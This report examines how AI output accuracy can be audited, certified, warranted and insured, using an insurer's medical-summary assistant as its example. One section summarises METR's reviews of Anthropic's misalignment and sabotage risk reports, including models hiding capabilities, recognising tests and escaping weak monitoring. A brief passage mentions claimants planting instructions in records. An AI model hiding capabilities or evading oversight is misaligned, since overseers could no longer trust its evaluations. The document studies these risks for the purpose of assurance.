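These schemes are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will require vendors of "high-risk" AI systems to assess their products. The high-risk list includes systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It doesn't include claims handling by private insurers, so the summarising assistant might not need to be assessed until the insurer used it to decide what to charge someone.

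The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. The provider must state the accuracy figures and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. For most listed uses, including insurance, the provider carries out the conformity assessment internally, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Outside bodies take part mainly for biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The CE mark on an insurance system would therefore rest on what the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls a first-party declaration.

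The Act relies on technical standards for the details, and a provider that follows the official ones is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original 2025 deadline for writing them. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management, so it is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a test of outputs. Partly because of the delay, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as insurance, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For now, a vendor can't cite an EU conformity mark as evidence that its summaries are correct, and even a later mark would show only that the vendor had chosen a metric and declared the result.

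### Why US bank guidance leaves out generative AI

Banks have more experience than most companies in checking models they didn't build. Since 2011, US regulators have advised them on "model risk", the danger of losing money through decisions based on a model's output. On April 17, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 advice. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other AI models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, makes the same exclusion in its main text.

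Although the guidance excludes generative AI, the footnote leaves each bank responsible for choosing suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to request information soon on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

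The Federal Reserve's guidance doesn't apply to insurers, but an insurer could borrow its methods. The guidance divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining a model's design, assumptions and data. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor might withhold its code, data or method, but still considers it sound practice to understand the vendor's model. A vendor that rents its model from another company would struggle to help customers understand it.

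Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. This works well for a model that predicts which borrowers will default, because the bank eventually finds out who did. No later event reveals whether a medical summary was faithful, so the insurer would still need its doctors to check the summaries.

### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits designed for the developers of the most capable models. It begins with "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong to generalize from it to the whole, and describes four ways this can happen.

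"Portfolio blindness" means that the auditor examines the developer's flagship model and misses a riskier one. The vendor may be renting a cheaper version that nobody audited. "Configuration drift" means that the system changes after the audit even though the weights stay the same, as when Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its answers short. A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. For example, a model might summarise any 30 pages accurately, and the software that picks the 30 pages might work as designed, but together they could omit the page about allergies. The auditor may also examine a well-protected public service while the developer leaves its training systems or stored weights exposed to theft or tampering.

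Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far an audit has ruled out such errors. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | Cost | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, safety documents, incident records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
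| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

They judged that AAL-3 was then at least very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

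The levels differ most in how far the auditor takes the company's word:

| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
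| AAL-3 | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Collusion among several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At AAL-2, an auditor would also confirm that the audited model is the one the company has deployed, which would help an insurer. At AAL-4, this confirmation would include hardware attestation.

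However, a level describes confidence in a conclusion, and that conclusion may have nothing to do with summaries. Brundage and colleagues mention false medical information as a failure developers need to prevent, but their audits concentrate on large-scale harm. When they compared their risk categories with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, they excluded cases without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. One false diagnosis in one claimant's summary could easily fall below that threshold, even if a thousand such errors would not.

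A smaller, cheaper check would be more informative for the insurer's purpose. If a doctor charges $200 an hour, reading 500 summaries at 15 minutes each costs $25,000, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for AAL-1. The company-wide audit would instead be useful for judging whether to believe the developer when it says that a model hasn't changed, or that it has disclosed all serious incidents.

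### What outside reviewers have done since

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has done several more reviews since. In March 2026, it published a review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, working from an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. The reviewers did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

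The pilot in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was broader. It covered one month and assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that assessing a company periodically looks much more promising than assessing a single model on its release. This is similar to Brundage and colleagues' warning about portfolio blindness, since a company may use a model internally long before selling it.

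### METR's October review of Anthropic

The most instructive case for the insurer is a review in which the auditor accepted a company's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. The auditor reviewed one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes.

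*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers state that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

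The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

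A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capability may not hold for the next, more capable model. The insurer would face the same problem if an auditor reported that the assistant was low-risk because claims handlers still read most of the records. That might be true only until the handlers began to rely on the summaries, and the auditor would not have established whether the summaries were faithful. An insurer that read only the verdict would miss this.

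The examples missing from the public report also matter, because its readers had no way to know that the private version made the monitoring look worse. Jurkovic and colleagues could discover this with access to a single document, which is a good argument for even brief outside review.

METR's next review went deeper. Its staff analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. The review looks closer to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was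 low, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It was published on November 5, 113 days after the date it assessed.

By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers the same access as its employees under a separate arrangement, which could shorten such delays in future. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes several security specialists who welcomed this. One of them, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, also objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and leave much of the company unexamined. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but six people could answer a narrower question well if their report made clear what they hadn't looked at.

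None of these reviews was designed to measure whether Claude's everyday answers are correct. METR studies catastrophic risks, and a model could pose very little such risk but still regularly confuse patients with their mothers.

### The White House accord

Outside audits are about to become more common. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House listed as SpaceX in December. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

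- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and oversees repairs

The AI Responsibility Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he also described the approach as "self-policing".

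The companies agreed on deadlines when they met officials on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then.

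No term of the accord specifically concerns whether a model's output is correct. The closest wording is in the introduction, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. It calls for controls to ensure that the companies' technology "behaves as intended". This could be read generously to cover invented diagnoses, which are presumably unintended. But the controls are for areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and for preventing models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. A company could add factual accuracy to these areas, but nothing obliges it to. The external auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which resembles the question in a SOC 2 report.

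The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls have to be in place, but under ISAE 3000 an accountant would need suitable criteria before accepting the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Until they do, six auditors could each use a different method to conclude that a company's controls work.

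## What vendors promise and what insurers cover

Even without an auditor's opinion, the vendor could promise in its contract with the insurer that its summaries are faithful and agree to pay when one is wrong. Whether it can afford to depends partly on what the model developer has promised the vendor, and developers promise very little about accuracy.

### What the model developers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer outputs "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Customers must decide for themselves whether an output suits their purpose, and must tell their own users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently. A vendor that follows this rule will warn the insurer to check every fact in a summary, even though the insurer bought the assistant to avoid that work.

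In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI gives customers one real warranty, that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation stated a maximum error rate for summaries, the warranty would cover it. But OpenAI also states in the agreement that it doesn't guarantee accurate content. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a version dated January 1, 2026 has the same limit on damages and the same kind of indemnity, which is a promise to pay if someone else sues the customer.

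| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of outputs | Disclaimed | Disclaimed |
| Warranty | Only that it has the right to sign the contract | The service matches its documentation |
| Usual limit on damages | The last 12 months' fees | The last 12 months' fees |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, except in cases such as gross negligence |
| Lawsuits against the customer that the developer will pay for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |

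Google Cloud also says its generative AI indemnities cover intellectual property claims. None of these indemnities would help a vendor if a claimant sued it over an invented diagnosis. The developers probably find copyright claims easier to cover because they know what they trained their models on, whereas the harm from a wrong summary depends on what the customer does with it.

The terms are even stricter for medical uses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information, and state that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using output about a person to make insurance or medical decisions about them. Those consumer terms don't govern the vendor's product, but a claims handler who pasted a record into a personal ChatGPT account to help decide a claim would break them.

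### Why the vendor can't pass on a promise

Many vendors repeat the developer's disclaimer. The software company IPsoft says it has not tested or verified the outputs of its AI features and does not guarantee their accuracy. It also declines to cover intellectual property claims over those outputs, so its customers get less protection on that point than Anthropic's or OpenAI's customers do.

A vendor can promise its customer more than the developer promised the vendor, but it must cover the difference itself. Suppose it writes 50,000 summaries a year, pays the developer 50 cents for each, or $25,000 in total, and guarantees to the insurer that they are accurate. If an invented diagnosis then leads the insurer to reject a valid claim, at a cost of $400,000, the vendor owes the insurer that amount but could recover at most $25,000 from the developer. To recover anything, it would have to show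 that the developer broke a promise, and the developer never promised accurate summaries.

OpenAI's agreement would also require the vendor to cover OpenAI's costs if the claimant sued OpenAI over the vendor's application.

OpenAI's business customers can leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but they have only five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide. Detecting a doubled error rate would take 1,150 hours of checking, so a vendor using the service would need about 29 doctors working full time to finish within that week.

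### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells hospitals software for drafting clinical summaries, did advertise specific error rates. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same threshold.

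Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, so if the claimed rate applied to whole summaries, no more than about 54 of them should have contained a severe hallucination. Supporting that rate by testing alone would require about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations.

On September 18, 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). The state alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were using the product. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but Pieces paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing.

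Instead, Pieces agreed to make certain disclosures for five years. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* explains that the company must say what any metric it advertises means and how the metric was calculated. It must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the product is for, and which known limitations or misuses could harm patients. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces does not have to explain a metric if it has an outside auditor substantiate it.

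These duties have some force. Under *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58* (Public.Law), breaking such an agreement is initial evidence of a violation, and the agreement doesn't stop individuals from suing.

Pieces said that it had reported its rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said never mentioned safety. It also said it had developed its own scale for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries because the industry had no common one.

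The state never proved in court that the rate was wrong. If Pieces' scale counted very few mistakes as severe, the rate could have been accurate on that scale and still have led hospitals to believe that the summaries hardly ever contained errors. Requiring Pieces to define the metric was therefore a sensible remedy, although a hospital would still need the test data to check the rate.

### Why a number is riskier than a disclaimer

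The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also challenged specific claims about AI. In April 2025, it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. In another case, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over its "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

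Regulators and customers can check a stated error rate of "fewer than 1 in 100,000" and show that it is false if the actual rate is 1 in 1,000. They can't do this with "outputs may be inaccurate", which is true of almost any model. Under US contract law, a specific factual statement can also become an express warranty, which a general disclaimer elsewhere in the contract often can't cancel. However, these rules were written for goods, and courts don't always apply them to online software.

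This discourages vendors from testing their assistants and publishing the results. A vendor that tests its assistant, finds serious errors in 1% of summaries and advertises that figure takes on much more legal risk than a competitor that never tests and disclaims accuracy. OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 2% for GPT-6 Astra, but it does not promise to maintain that rate in its contract with business customers.

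The Pieces settlement suggests that vendors can publish a number more safely if they state exactly what they counted and how. A count of the errors in last quarter's sample remains true even if the next quarter is worse.

### How an underwriter would set a price

A vendor that wants to promise more can buy liability insurance. The company selling it, the underwriter, would start from the expected yearly cost:

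expected cost = summaries × error rate × share of errors that lead to a claim × average cost of a claim

If 1% of 50,000 summaries contained an error, 1 error in 100 led to a claim and the average claim cost $40,000, the underwriter would expect five claims costing $200,000 in total. It would then add its expenses, a profit and a margin for bad years.

Almost every number in that example is a guess. The earlier check of 500 summaries gave an error rate between 0.3% and 2.3%, so the expected cost could be anywhere from $60,000 to $460,000. Testing doesn't show how many errors lead to claims, which an underwriter would normally learn from years of past claims.

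The average cost of a claim is also uncertain, because a single false statement can lead to a very large demand. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company that blamed incorrect Google search results for $24 million in lost sales in 2024 and demanded $110 million. Plaintiffs' demands are a poor guide to what courts will award, but underwriters have few finished cases to use instead.

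The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, quotes a report that US litigation related to generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. That shows rising overall danger but doesn't help insurers set a price, because the number of companies using generative AI grew enormously too. The risk to each company may have risen much less, or even fallen.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the think tank CSIS says the most basic problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether their controls exist. Vendors with the worst summaries have the most reason to buy cover, which is adverse selection. A vendor that has bought cover may also stop paying doctors to check its summaries, which is moral hazard. An underwriter that can't detect either problem has to charge careful and careless vendors similar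 prices.

### When every customer fails at once

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an underwriter insures 100 vendors, each with a 5% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It expects to pay $5 million a year. If the losses are independent, $11 million will cover its claims in 99.6% of years.

Now suppose all 100 vendors rent the same model, and the only danger is a fault that affects them all. Each vendor still has a 5% chance of a loss and the expected payment is still $5 million, but the underwriter now pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $100 million in the other. Selling more policies reduces the relative risk in the first case but not in the second.

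Real losses would fall somewhere between these extremes, because vendors give models different instructions and use them for different tasks. Nobody has good figures for how far this spreads the risk. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned earlier in 2026 that a fault in a widely used model could cause claims in several sectors at once, according to Reinsurance News.

The same thing can happen within one company. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* warns that AI can repeat a single error across many decisions. If an employee misreads an abbreviation, the error affects only the records that employee handles, but the assistant might misread it in every record.

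Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, gives the example of a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider that cost between $5 billion and $15 billion by industry estimates. Customers notice an outage at once, but a model update that caused more omissions could go unnoticed for months while losses accumulated.

### Gallagher Re's verdict on current tests

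Gallagher Re's June 2026 white paper, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, concluded that current methods of evaluating AI models "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, who wrote its summary of the paper, says insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether many customers' models could fail together.

Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) describes several problems with AI benchmarks. Benchmarks reward correct answers on fixed tasks, but a model with a high score can still make inconsistent decisions or misread its instructions. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Training for the same narrow tests may also make models more alike, and so more likely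 to fail together. Fixed tasks also can't cover the practically unlimited inputs a model might receive in use.

Some tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate good risks from bad ones. The paper cites scores of about 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a science test and 98% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a programming test. If two vendors' models both score 98%, an underwriter can't use that score to set different prices for them, and a programming score is even less useful if neither vendor sells a programming product.

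The paper's main example is Anthropic's Mythos, a model released only to selected partners. Pocock argues that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". This goes too far as a general rule, because insurers can also price risk from past losses, as car insurers do with decades of accident records. But AI developers replace their models so often that insurance claims involving one model may arrive after customers have moved to the next. Until underwriters know which past claims are relevant to a new model, they have to rely heavily on testing.

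Restricted access matters less for the medical assistant, because its vendor rents a commercially available model and can let an underwriter test the whole product. Cost isn't a serious obstacle for a large contract either. The paper puts the price of running Artificial Analysis's main set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 at just under $5,000. Those tests don't measure the assistant's summaries, but having a doctor check 500 of them might cost only $25,000.

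According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re wants tests that use real inputs, include attacks and continue as models change. It also wants them to measure hallucination rates, consistency and the chance of shared failures. Such tests would help underwriters better estimate how often models fail, but they would still need claims data to learn what the failures cost.

### The 2026 exclusions

Many insurers have responded by excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. Older policies often neither covered nor excluded it explicitly, which the industry calls "silent" cover. In January 2026, three standard exclusions for commercial general liability policies became available from ISO, an organisation owned by the data company Verisk that writes standard US policy wording. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions:

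| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as defamation. CG 40 47 can apply even if AI did only a small part of the work. For example, a builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a claim connected to that estimate.

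*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports the best count of generative AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level filing records for them by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one.

A second article by Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, names Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley among the insurers that had filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions by April. The 2,369 filings do not establish the title's claim, because a filing lets an insurer add an exclusion to its policies in a state but does not show how many policies have it. A lawyer quoted by Jergler expected the extent to become clear only as customers renewed their policies. Courts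 have yet to test the exclusions, according to National Law Review.

The three forms wouldn't affect every loss from a bad summary. If the assistant omits a penicillin allergy and a hospital relies on the summary, the patient's injury falls within the CG 40 47 exclusion. If the summary leads the insurer to pay a claim it should have rejected, the loss is financial, which general liability insurance doesn't usually cover anyway. The vendor would need errors and omissions insurance for that. Some of the filings also exclude generative AI from errors and omissions policies, so the vendor should read both policies.

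### Cover that companies can buy

Other insurers do sell cover for AI failures. The consultant Joerg Proeve compares the main products in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold its aiSure cover since 2018. Armilla and AIUC are newer and work as Lloyd's coverholders, which arrange policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's market.

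| Seller | What it assesses | What can lead to a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, aiSure | The model's performance | Accuracy falls below an agreed threshold, or outputs are discriminatory |
| Armilla | The customer's AI system, drawing on more than 500 past evaluations | Someone makes a claim over harm from an AI tool that underperformed |
| AIUC | The customer's AI system, in thousands of simulated attacks under the AIUC-1 standard | Someone makes a liability claim over what the system did |

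When Armilla launched its cover in 2025, it gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. The AIUC-1 standard deals with security, privacy and safety as well as reliability, and it requires outside testing for hallucinations. AIUC certifies a system before offering insurance, which Beazley provides. AIUC's first publicly named customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

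Proeve's comparison gives no policy limits or payouts for any of the three. It describes AI liability claims as sparse and the total premium for dedicated cover as immaterial. He has also not seen a public demonstration of how a test result predicts the number and cost of claims. These policies therefore show that some companies will insure the risk, but not yet that they have priced it correctly.

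Many insurers sell AI cover without testing the AI. According to Proeve, technology companies can add AI cover to standard policies from insurers such as Hiscox and Hartford, which base the premium on factors like revenue and past claims. A vendor could buy such a policy without anyone reading the summaries its AI writes.

### What it means to insure an error rate

The vendor could buy coverage like aiSure for its summaries. Suppose the vendor guarantees the insurer that, when doctors check 500 random summaries at the end of the year, they will find no more than five serious errors. If they find six or more, the vendor pays the insurer $1 million, and the underwriter reimburses the vendor.

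| True rate of serious errors | Chance of six or more in 500 | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.2% | $42,000 |
| 1% | 38% | $384,000 |
| 2% | 93% | $935,000 |

The underwriter could set this price without knowing how the model works, but would have difficulty deciding which row applies. If an earlier check found 5 errors in 500 summaries, all three error rates are plausible, and the highest expected payment is 22 times the lowest. The underwriter would have to charge a high premium to protect itself, even if the true rate were 0.5%. Checking 5,000 summaries first would narrow the range considerably and might cost less than the extra premium.

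However, neither the policy nor its price certifies that the assistant interprets records correctly. The underwriter only needs to predict how many errors the doctors will count. If the doctors' guide doesn't count omissions as errors, the assistant could leave out every allergy without triggering a payment. The underwriter could also insure a terrible assistant profitably by charging enough, just as life insurers sell policies to people who are ill.

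A payment also does not correct the error. The insurer would receive $1 million, but a claimant given an invented diagnosis might never learn why it rejected the claim.

### Can insurance replace certification?

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes mandatory liability insurance for AI developers instead of private certification in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Several US proposals would have private organisations certify developers. Connecticut has created a pilot programme that may approve up to five such organisations, and a bill introduced in the House in July would require the largest developers to hire them. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, who would then have a financial reason to be lenient. It prefers insurance because an insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money.

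LawAI focuses on the most advanced models, but the argument also applies to medical summaries. An underwriter that expects to pay for bad summaries has a reason to test the assistant properly, charge careless vendors more and refuse to cover the worst. An earlier LawAI essay uses fire insurance to show how insurers can also improve safety. A fire-resistant house makes the neighbours safer too, so its owner gains only part of the benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gains much more of it.

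This is a good argument when the company that tests the system also bears the loss, but that isn't always the case. AIUC certifies the system and Beazley provides the insurance, so unless the two have agreed to share losses, a mistake by AIUC costs Beazley money. AIUC would still suffer if Beazley stopped working with it, but an accounting firm that signs bad opinions faces a similar risk of losing clients.

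Proeve raises the opposite problem, that an evaluation isn't independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. This matters less to the underwriter, which risks its own money and would only hurt itself by flattering the vendor, than to anyone else who wants to rely on the result. The underwriter can profit from insuring a poor system if the premium is high enough, has no duty to publish its findings, and may want to sell more policies. A customer who learns only that the assistant is insured doesn't know whether the underwriter expects one serious error in 1,000 summaries or one in 20.

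Correlated losses weaken the argument further. An underwriter can lose no more than its policy limits or its capital, whichever is smaller. In the earlier example of 100 vendors renting one model, an underwriter with $20 million in capital would look very profitable in 19 years out of 20 and go bankrupt in the other, leaving $80 million of claims unpaid. Its owners would have less reason to prevent the fault than the people it would harm. Regulators can require more capital, but they would need an estimate of the correlation to decide how much.

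Catastrophe bonds could provide some of that capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from an AI developer. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the money would go towards the losses. It would be held in a separate account, so it would still be available if the underwriter went bankrupt. But somebody still has to define the event and decide whether it has happened, which is much easier for a hurricane than for a model that has begun to misread medical records.

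The history of cyber insurance is also discouraging. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Proeve recalls that applicants would claim to use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, but half the time they hadn't set it up properly. Insurers started checking for themselves only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. They had money at stake throughout, but until losses rose, checking cost more than accepting what applicants said.

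Bad summaries might never produce such a wave. An underwriter pays for claims, and many errors, such as omissions that benefit the claimant, don't lead to a claim. The vendor could go years without one, and its underwriter might lower the premium as a result.

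## What a credible certificate would have to contain

Suppose the vendor and the insurer dropped the word "faithful" and tried to write a certificate that a third party could sign. For the medical-summary assistant, it might read: "When this version summarises typed English records of up to 140 pages from the listed hospitals, fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries contain a serious error."

To make that sentence credible, they would need the seven elements below. The costs assume that the assistant writes one million summaries a year and that doctors charge $50 per summary (15 minutes at $200 an hour).

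| Element | Available now? | Cost | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a serious error | In part | $50,000 for two doctors to try a scoring guide on 500 summaries | A guide that doctors apply consistently to omissions |
| Permitted inputs | Yes | Some programming | A reliable way to recognise unusual records |
| Independent test | Yes | $150,000 for 3,000 summaries | Good measurements of how many errors doctors miss |
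| Link to the system in use | If the vendor runs the model itself | Perhaps five times the usual cost of running the model | Proof from developers that rent out their models |
| Monitoring | Yes | $180,000 a year for 300 summaries a month | AI judges that stay accurate as records change |
| Events that void the certificate | Yes, by contract | $150,000 for each full retest | Notice of every change the developer makes |
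| Remedy | Yes | Up to $2 million a year in expected losses | Data on what errors cost |

If the system never changed, the definition, test and monitoring would cost $380,000 in the first year, or 38 cents a summary.

### Defining a serious error

The definition of a serious error has to cover more than invented facts. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that summarising involves choosing how to express the status of the evidence, so a fluent and mostly accurate summary can still change the clinical meaning. For example, it could turn "possible diabetes, awaiting test" into "diabetes". The guide could define a serious error as any false statement, omission or change in certainty that would lead a competent claims handler to a different decision.

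Doctors would still disagree about omissions. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that marks sentences in a summary that the record may not support, and sentences in the record that the summary may have wrongly left out. The system's target was to leave no more than 15% of the true omissions unmarked, on average. On 15 consultation notes, the same output met the target according to one clinician, with 6.7% unmarked, and missed it according to another, with 21.0% unmarked.

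### Limiting the inputs

Engineers already certify some safety systems only for stated conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, give the example of automatic emergency braking assured only for "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". The vendor's software could similarly refuse handwritten scans, records over 140 pages, and records from claimants instead of directly from hospitals. Refusing claimants' copies would also make it harder for them to plant instructions.

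Software can easily check a record's length and sender, but recognising an unusual kind of case may take another model. The limits matter because test results may not hold outside them. Bedi and colleagues found that their method was less reliable on documents of a new kind or a different length until they recalibrated it.

### Testing 3,000 summaries

The insurer should draw the test records at random, and the doctors should report to the insurer. If the doctors find no serious errors in 3,000 summaries, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious errors is about 0.1%, by the formula for a clean test.

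A good assistant could easily fail this test. One that makes a serious error in 1 summary out of 2,500 is well within the limit, but has only a 30% chance of completing 3,000 without one. A test that allowed up to ten serious errors in 17,000 summaries would be fairer. It would also support a limit of 0.1%, and the same assistant would have about a 91% chance of passing, but the doctors would cost $850,000.

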